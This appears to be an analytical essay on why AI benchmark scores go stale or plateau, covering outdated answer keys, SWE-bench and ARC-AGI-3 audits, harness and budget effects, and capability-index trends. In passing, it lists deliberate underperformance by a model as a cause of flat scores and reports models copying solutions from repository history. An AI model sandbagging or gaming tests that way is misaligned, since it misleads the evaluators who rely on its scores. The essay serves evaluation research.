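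The study groups "ChatGPT" and GPT-3.5 in one discontinued family, which accounts for 2,070 records with a median lag of eight quarters. Some of the researchers behind those records had probably used a newer model under the ChatGPT name, as many in the other audit's check had. Half of the randomised trials don't specify a version in their title or abstract, so the 62% may be too high.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured the lag in model generations, using six generations. Trials were 2.81 generations behind and preprints 1.73. Study designs ranked similarly but not identically on the two measures (a correlation of 0.72), and the paper reports the measures separately.

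### Answer keys that go out of date

A result with a stale degree of zero can still be out of date because the answer key is old. The answer key for SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists China as the world's most populated country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five benchmarks of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. With these they compared the answer keys and the responses of eight models, using three measures:

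- **Dataset Drift Score:** the share of time-sensitive questions on which the key disagrees with the current fact.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** the share on which a model gives the current answer and loses the point because the key is old.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** the share of a model's answers that match current facts minus the share that match the key. If it is positive, updating the key would raise the model's score.

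GPT-4o-mini gave the most current answers of the eight models. The last column shows its alignment gap multiplied by the share of questions that are time-sensitive, which gives the gap in points on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate | Alignment gap | Effect on whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 7.6 points | +0.2 points |
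| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 4.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 13.0 points | +1.3 points |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 15.6 points | +3.1 points |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 14.9 points | +1.7 points |

Jiang and colleagues report that between 24% and 64% of time-sensitive answers are outdated, but both ends of that range look wrong. They are the drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions, and they match, to two decimal places, the paper's figures for how often the model Qwen2.5-14B gave the current answer on those benchmarks. This suggests a copying error.

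The paper's other results also conflict with these two scores. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the current fact on 77.8% of time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% on which it didn't match the key. It matched both on the remaining 60.7%, so the key must still be correct for those questions, and at most 39% of its answers can be outdated. On Natural Questions, the model's answer matched either the key or the current fact, but not both, 35% of the time, so the drift score should be at least 35%. These bounds could be off by a few points because a language model judged whether the answers matched.

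Drift scores cover only time-sensitive questions, so outdated answers affect a much smaller share of the whole benchmark. On TruthfulQA, 19.6% of questions are time-sensitive, and the answers to 36.9% of those appear outdated. That is 7.2% of the test, so a perfect model with up-to-date knowledge could score about 93%. On TriviaQA, it would lose less than one point. Some of the apparent drift also comes from errors in the web search, since human checkers accepted only 89.5% of a sample of the retrieved answers.

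An outdated answer key tends to penalise better models more. Jiang and colleagues found that in the Qwen family, larger models' answers matched current facts more often and outdated keys less often. They tested no frontier models, so the penalty for today's best models could be larger.

BoolQ also shows that an old answer isn't always wrong. The benchmark normally supplies a passage with each question. When Jiang and colleagues included it, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from 4.4 points to −14.9, because the model followed the passage instead of its own knowledge. They describe this as outdated text misleading the model, but BoolQ was designed as a reading test, so answering from the passage is the correct behavior.

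### What a paper has to report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers using it report the exact model version, how they accessed it and when they tested it. They also state why they chose that tier of model, what they compared it with and whether their claim is about the frontier, models in everyday use or one tier. Other items cover reasoning mode and effort, tools, the agent harness, prompts, sampling settings and the number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

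Of the full texts the audit could assess, only 1.2% reported every setting that applied to their model. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether that mode was on, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract.

The paper recommends that journals reject submissions without three of the items: the model version, the type of claim and the reasoning mode. The separate specification for the checklist requires the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule is better for measuring staleness, because calculating the gap at testing requires the test date. The reasoning mode should also be compulsory, since the index is based on the assumption that the model ran at its best.

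None of the 13 item titles refers to the benchmark's version or the date of its answer key, so authors should add both. All of this fits into two or three sentences, for example: "We tested gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through OpenAI's API from 12 to 14 November 2024, with no tools, a temperature of 0 and one attempt per question. We used the benchmark's second version, whose answer key dates from June 2024." The prompts and code can go in an appendix.

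If a paper omits the test date, a reader can still put limits on the gap at testing, because the researchers must have run the test after the model came out and before the paper did. For a GPT-4o study published just after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the test took place between May 2024 and publication, so the gap was at most 21.2 points. The total lag in September 2026 is about 38 points whatever the test date. If the paper names the model only as "ChatGPT", the total is also uncertain, and a reader can calculate it for the weakest and strongest models the name could have meant at the time.

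## Finding out why scores have flattened

When the best score on a benchmark stops rising, the cause may be the tasks, the test conditions, the record of results or the models. The table lists the possible causes in a practical order to check them. The first two checks need mostly public information, the next three require rerunning models, and the later ones require experts or new tasks. Several causes can act at once, so the remaining checks are still useful after one cause is found.

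| Cause | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard lacks new models | The record holder is months old and newer flagship models have no entry | Look for scores in developers' reports, or run the missing models |
| Too few tasks | A handful of tasks separates the leading models | Compare models task by task over repeated runs |
| A limiting harness | Models lose track of long tasks, or score higher in their developers' own software | Run the same model in a second harness |
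| Too small a computing budget | Many attempts end at the time or token limit | Keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising |
| Safety filters | Refusals cluster in topics such as cybersecurity | Count refusals, and test a version without the filter if possible |
| Broken or mislabelled tasks | Unrelated models fail the same tasks | Have experts audit those tasks |
| Leaked answers that raised earlier scores | Older models do much worse on new tasks of the same kind | Compare old and new models on unpublished tasks |
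| Deliberate underperformance | A model fails tasks easier than others it solves | Look for the missing ability under other test conditions |
| A real limit of current models | Models fail the same sound tasks in every harness and at every budget | Rule out the other causes, then try easier versions of the tasks |

Leaked answers can flatten a benchmark's curve by inflating the scores of earlier models. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of them, so it scores 68%. A later model that can solve 70%, and had none of the answers in its training data, scores 70%. The leaderboard shows a gain of 2 points when the real gain is 10.

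### Comparing failures task by task

A total score doesn't show most of these causes, but a record of which models failed which tasks can distinguish them. Suppose an evaluator runs five models from different developers four times each, for 20 attempts at each task. If all 20 attempts at a task fail, the evaluator should audit the task, because bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row 24% of the time, but five such models will fail all 20 attempts less than 0.1% of the time.

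If a model solves a task in some runs and fails it in others, the task can be solved, and the failures point to noise or poor reliability. Averaging over more runs steadies the score but won't make the model reliable, and unreliability is a weakness for anyone who needs a job done correctly every time.

The models have to be unrelated because related models share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. If five versions of one model fail the same question, that is little more evidence than one version failing it.

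When every model fails a task, the task may be hard or the test environment may be broken. The evaluator can check the environment by running the official solution through the harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example when their tests need internet access. Even if the official solution passes, the task may be unfair, because the tests may accept only that solution.

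The tasks that pass an audit are the best evidence of a real limit in the models. If models still fail them with another harness and a larger budget, testing easier versions can show which ability the models lack. For example, a model might fix bugs in one file but never bugs that span five files, and its overall score wouldn't show that specific weakness.

### SWE-bench Verified

Several of these causes affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

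The audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if its function has a different name. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One of these tasks comes from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one. The other 7 have miscellaneous faults.

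If no model can pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling formula gives a maximum score of 83.6%. In that case, the record of 80.9% was less than 3 points below the maximum, which would explain why scores rose slowly.

The real ceiling is probably higher. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling is at least 89.8% for a model with the same knowledge as GPT-5.2. If the record holder in February also passed 31 flawed tasks, it was still failing about 44 sound ones. On those assumptions, models could still have gained almost 9 points by solving sound tasks, so the plateau was partly due to their own limits.

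GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks from memory. The tasks come from public code that many AI developers train models on. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in Django around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, with up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5 had the solution while asking the questions, so for the strongest cases OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. The published examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but they don't show how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score.

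OpenAI goes further and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the record rose by 6 points in the six months before the audit, so exposure could account for the whole rise. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of those 31 earlier models had already solved. If they had solved most of them, exposure would explain little of the recent gain.

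### Scores above the implied ceiling

Less than two months after the audit, a model passed the implied ceiling by 10 points. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on that model, reports that the model scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% in June. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had held back an analysis of SWE-bench scores because the test seemed to saturate well below 100%, and had doubted that 93.9% was possible.

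If the count of 82 flawed tasks is right, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of them and Fable 5 at least 57. As with GPQA Diamond, leaked answers, good guesses or an overly strict audit could explain these passes. A model could guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, for example by following the project's usual way of naming functions.

Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's results for signs of a leak, using a method described in *SWE-bench*, another page of the outside summary. A Claude model estimated how likely each fix was to have come from memory, giving weight to verbatim code and distinctive comments. Anthropic then dropped every task flagged for any model from all the models' scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks and cut Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, leaving at least 9.6 points of the original 13.1-point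 lead on SWE-bench Verified.

This is good evidence that verbatim recall doesn't explain most of the improvement between the two models. It is weaker evidence about the 93.9%, because exposure could have inflated both models' scores equally and left the gap between them unchanged. The filter could also miss a model that remembers a useful fact and writes its own code around it, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with `edit_only`.

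Evaluators could test this more directly by reporting scores separately for the 82 flawed tasks and the other 418. They could then rename the functions that the hidden tests require, leaving the descriptions and the rest of the code unchanged. If the new names follow the project's conventions, a model that infers names from those conventions would still pass, while one that had memorised the old names would start to fail.

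The later scores agree better with Epoch AI's older estimate of a 5–10% error rate, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%. Epoch AI's earlier review of the benchmark called the rate "relatively low". If leaks didn't help Fable 5, its 95% score means at most 25 tasks are impossible to pass. But Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A task can be passable and still be a poor test if passing it requires a lucky guess or remembering the answer.

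Passing doesn't guarantee a good fix either. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. The fixes came from models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so the result may not hold for newer ones. But the review shows that the benchmark can accept inadequate fixes as well as reject good ones, and you can't tell from a higher score which kind of error has become less common.

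### SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

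Scores had not flattened on this test. OpenAI reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 70%. But by the human count, the top-scoring model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken tasks.

Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. OpenAI found tests that barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix gets full credit. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-based review chose it for 4.1%. If a model could pass all of these tasks but none of the other broken ones, its highest possible score would be 75% by the human figures and 77% by the agents'. The record is higher than both, so models must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements.

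The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned about the benchmark the day after OpenAI recommended it. Its author audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude and found that weak tests were the most common issue. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. The tests for another task instead fail a correct solution, because they come from a version of the software in which "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of".

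A commenter on the post later audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That puts the ceiling between 76% and 85%, a range that includes the record of 80.3%. The audit wasn't formally reviewed, but it counted the tasks that can't be passed, which determine the ceiling. OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks that are too lenient, so subtracting it from 100% understates the ceiling.

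OpenAI, which conducted both audits, also competes on these benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0% in its table for August 2026. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from discrediting the test. The independent findings make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem, but outside experts should repeat the count before anyone relies on the exact percentage.

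Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for a different reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the solutions from the projects' saved history. This kind of leak comes from the test environment, so better filtering of training data won't stop it. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes each project's history after the original issue and cuts off internet access.

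### How a harness can hold scores down

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and goal by trying things, and the score rewards solving levels in few actions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another.

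The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
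|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.4% at medium, 98.0% at low |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Much of Astra's apparent limit of a little over 60% came from the Standard harness, as the other column shows. In that harness, each step up from high effort added less, first 4.5 points and then 3.4, so someone who saw only the Standard column could reasonably conclude that Astra was nearing its limit.

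OpenAI had already described the mechanism in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness used at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

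ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score to prefer. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general future AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions few customers would choose.

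The right figure depends on the claim. Measuring progress between models requires keeping the harness the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Of the 92-point difference in the reports, 55 points came with the new model and 37 with the change of harness.

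The 99.9% score refutes the claim that current AI can't solve these games, since one fair success is enough to do so. ARC Prize ran the test itself, on games it doesn't publish, and the adapter uses features available to any developer who pays for OpenAI's service. But Astra achieved the score with its memory system, so a user who runs the model without it shouldn't expect the same performance.

Other harnesses may have similar effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher score needs an independent check because the harness's makers reported it and the two scores may not cover the same games.

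Before blaming a model for a low score, an evaluator should confirm that the harness can reproduce a known good score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how the centre reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 before testing other models. A match doesn't prove that the harness suits every developer's model, but a clear shortfall is a reason to stop and find out how the two setups differ.

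### Time, tokens and refusals

An agent can also fail because it runs out of time or tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview averaged 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reached 92.1% with relaxed time limits. If nothing else changed between the runs, the original time limits caused more than half of its failures. A longer time limit also lets a model use more tokens, so this result doesn't separate the effect of extra time from that of extra tokens.

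Epoch AI's results on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026, after Epoch raised the token limits and improved the harness and test environments. Because all three changed together, the gain can't be attributed to the higher token limits alone. Epoch reran key models and now plots only results from the new version by default, since a line through both versions would mix gains from better testing with gains from better models.

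Counting the attempts that end at the token limit shows whether the limit affects scores. Epoch now lets models generate up to 2 million tokens per task and has seen them reach that limit only when something goes wrong, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop, so raising it further would probably change little. If a fifth of attempts ended at the limit, the score would be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

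ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models spend more time reasoning. An evaluator can use the point where they level off to choose a budget, but Astra's results show that a model can level off far lower in one harness than in another. A model can also score higher while writing less. GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score with much less text because it no longer had to keep working out the same rules.

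Safety filters lower scores, and the drop is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two have the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and when a filter is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can take over. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Mythos 5 on tests that don't trigger the filters, and about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests that do.

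Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, so the reported score reflects both models. Suppose Fable 5 would have succeeded on 90% of those attempts and Opus 4.8 succeeds on 75%. The switches would then lower the score by about 3 points, which is enough to hide a typical gain between releases.

Refused tasks aren't a random sample and may be harder than the rest, so dropping them from the score doesn't solve the problem. A better approach is to report the refusal rate beside the full score and to test the model without the filter if the developer allows it. Someone choosing a product should still use the filtered version's score, since customers will get the same refusals.

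### Missing and selected scores

A benchmark can also look flat because the best models aren't on its leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 had no published result on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra came out. Restricted access can cause such gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that only a limited set of partners would get the model, so most outside evaluators couldn't test it. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that all of the model's published scores came from Anthropic, without independent verification. A leaderboard that accepts only independent results would have left out the model's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and its curve would have stayed flat even though the best models had improved.

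Developers also stop reporting scores on some tests. Agarwal and Jain compared Indian models with four leading models from elsewhere and found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for any of the four. Scores on both tests are close to the maximum, so saturation is the likely reason. But the four models also have no reported scores on many tests that are far from saturated. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the study's SWE-bench Pro comparison but no reported score on three other coding tests.

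Agarwal and Jain list other explanations for a missing score. The developer may never have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may have left the test out to save money or present the model in a better light. Readers can seldom tell which from the public record, so a missing score isn't evidence that the model did badly or that the test is saturated.

Published scores can be selective too. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run. Anka Reuel, a lead researcher on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until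 the score improves. Others quoted in the report see last-minute changes as routine.

Reporting only the best of several runs can make scores look flat even when models are improving. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points from run to run, the best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points too high. If one developer reports its best run and the next reports an average, a real gain of 2 points disappears.

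A developer's earlier reports often help explain a missing score. If its last model scored 97% on a test and the new one has no result, the developer probably saw no point in running the test again. If the last model scored 60%, saturation is a poor explanation, and someone should run the test on the new model before drawing any conclusion from the missing score.

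## Checking a suspected slowdown against other measures

If scores stay flat after an evaluator has audited the tasks, changed the harness and raised the budget, they may reflect a real limit in the models, but perhaps only in the skill that the benchmark tests. A claim that AI progress as a whole has slowed needs results from other tests.

If progress has slowed, gains should shrink on several tests at once, including tests where scores are still far from 100%. On a test where models already score near 100%, results look much the same whether or not progress has slowed. On the curve that Ihle and Bynke fitted to FrontierMath Tier 4, three months at the recent pace would raise a score of 50% to 68%, while three months at half that pace would raise it to 59%, a difference of nine questions in a hundred. A score of 95% would rise to 97.6% at the recent pace and 96.5% at half that pace, a difference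 of about one question in a hundred.

The scores being compared have to come from the same test harness, because changing it can add or remove more points than months of progress. A real slowdown should also appear at several developers, since one company can have a failed training run or hold back a finished model. It should last through several releases, because scores rise in jumps with pauses between them. If only the test is stale, its scores level off while scores on sound, harder tests keep rising.

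Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare the pace of progress in two periods. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one long scale.

### How overlapping results become one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind the ECI. The method applies the same S-curve formula to every benchmark and uses only the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

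Suppose models A and B take an easy test with a slope of 1, and A scores 50% and B scores 88%. On the curve, B is 2 units more capable than A. B and a third model, C, then take a hard test with the same slope and score 27% and 73%. Those scores put the hard test's difficulty 1 unit above B's capability, and C's capability 1 unit above that difficulty. C is therefore 4 units more capable than A, although A and C never took the same test.

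In real data the slopes are unknown and the scores partly contradict one another, so a computer has to find the values that fit best overall. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all possible pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the scores. Some come from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions, others from outside sources with varying harnesses. Drop every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because it does little to connect the tests.
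2. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. Adjust all the values together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.
4. Fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

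The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130. The fit doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

The single number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average, though it was fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues also compared it with METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

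### Testing for a change of pace

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues plot the capability of each record-setting model against its release date and fit a line with one bend. They also estimate the date of the bend from the data. They count an acceleration as detected if the slope at least doubles after the bend.

The method was tested on artificial data with a known answer. In each simulation, benchmarks became harder at a steady rate while models began to improve faster on a set date. The program generated scores, ran the whole fit on them and searched for the point where progress sped up. With moderate noise, it found a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only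 a quarter of them did.

In simulations with no acceleration, the test also raised false alarms 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in pace, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 23%, even if the test never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration may build up gradually instead of starting at a single bend.

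On the real data, the bend falls in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which is just short of the test's threshold. Epoch AI reports that the rate rose from roughly 8 to 15 ECI points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on data from four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

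WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch suggests that recent training may not have targeted such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models, so the acceleration may have been weaker in other areas.

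Neither study was designed to find a slowdown. Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, so their error rates may not apply to slowdowns. Five of Epoch's eight curves can only get steeper, and a sixth is a straight line.

Plotting only record-setting models can hide a slowdown. If nobody sets a record for eight months, the plot gains no new points and the fitted slope doesn't change. Epoch's report also used a daily version of the data, which carries the best score forward until someone beats it, so a lull appears as a flat stretch. That version is the better one for checking a suspected slowdown.

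### The flat year after GPT-4

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has 128.8. The record score rose 2.6 points in those 14 months, or 2.2 points a year, and then rose about 15 points a year afterwards.

Some of this contrast comes from the choice of dates. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models, and GPT-4o was 1.7 points below it. The line rises 7.5 points between the two releases, but the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is only 2.6 points. This isn't conclusive, because the line is also based on faster progress up to February 2025. Even so, the year after an unusually large jump is a poor sample of the normal pace.

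The index is also imprecise in this range. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. If the errors are independent, the gain between the two models could be from −3 to 8 points. On the scale published in December 2025, the gain is about 4 points when converted to ECI units. But even a gain of 8 points in 14 months would be half the later pace, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

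The suspected slowdown may be partly due to which benchmarks were available. Of the 39 tests that Ho and colleagues list, 16 were released before 2023, 22 in April 2024 or later, and only one, GPQA, in between. Many of the older tests were already easy for models like GPT-4, and many of the newer ones were too hard for them, so the scale is based on little evidence around these models' level.

Other developers' models improved quickly during the same period:

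| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Gain | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | GPT-4o, May 2024: 128.8 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023: 119.5 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024: 126.5 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Google | PaLM 2-L, May 2023: 114.7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024: 127.2 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Meta | LLaMA-65B, February 2023: 109.7 | Llama 3-70B, April 2024: 122.6 | 12.9 | 11 |

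The individual figures are rough, and PaLM 2-L's interval is 21 points wide. Still, GPT-4's competitors closed most of the gap during the 352 days when nobody released a model that beat it on the index.

In spring 2024, the same table could have supported the opposite conclusion, that progress had hit a wall at GPT-4's level, since other developers would then have caught up and stopped there too. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower already knows that the goal is possible. Settling the question required scores from later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June, and an updated version reached 134.3 in October. The best non-reasoning models gained 8.8 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, so reasoning models can't be the only reason the lull ended.

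The best public models really did improve little in those 14 months, but most of the lull looks like a long gap between two large jumps. Even though it was longer than any gap since, it was not a reliable sign of a limit to progress.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI finds that the record rose in a straight line, at 14 points a year, from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to June 2026. The pace was about 15 points a year in both halves of that period. The record rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

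Two stretches within this period could have looked like a slowdown. The record rose only 0.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October, which left it 2.2 points below the trend, but it had returned to the trend by December. The second stretch ran from Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026 to mid-August, when none of the 20 additional models in Epoch's data beat Fable 5's score of 162.5. Many were small, cheap models, but they also included flagships such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

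GPT-6 Astra ended that pause in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI of 166, slightly above the 165.3 the trend predicted for early September. In November, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates that model's release to 9 November. For that date, the earlier trend predicted 168, with a 90% band that reached about 174. OpenAI and Google released newer flagships on 17 and 18 November, after Epoch's measurement.

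At face value, the record rose 11.5 points in the five months after Claude Fable 5, nearly twice the usual pace. But one release at the edge of the band is weak evidence of an acceleration, just as one quiet summer is weak evidence of a slowdown. The values may also come from different versions of the index. Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI has it at 166 a month later, a difference equal to seven weeks of normal progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new calculation method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. If the 174 comes from the new method and the trend from the old one, the change could explain part of the 6-point gap.

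Other developers have kept up. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place on a second index, run by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. That single score confirms the model's rank but not how fast models are improving. Some evidence also comes from outside mathematics and programming. According to Epoch AI, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty within six months.

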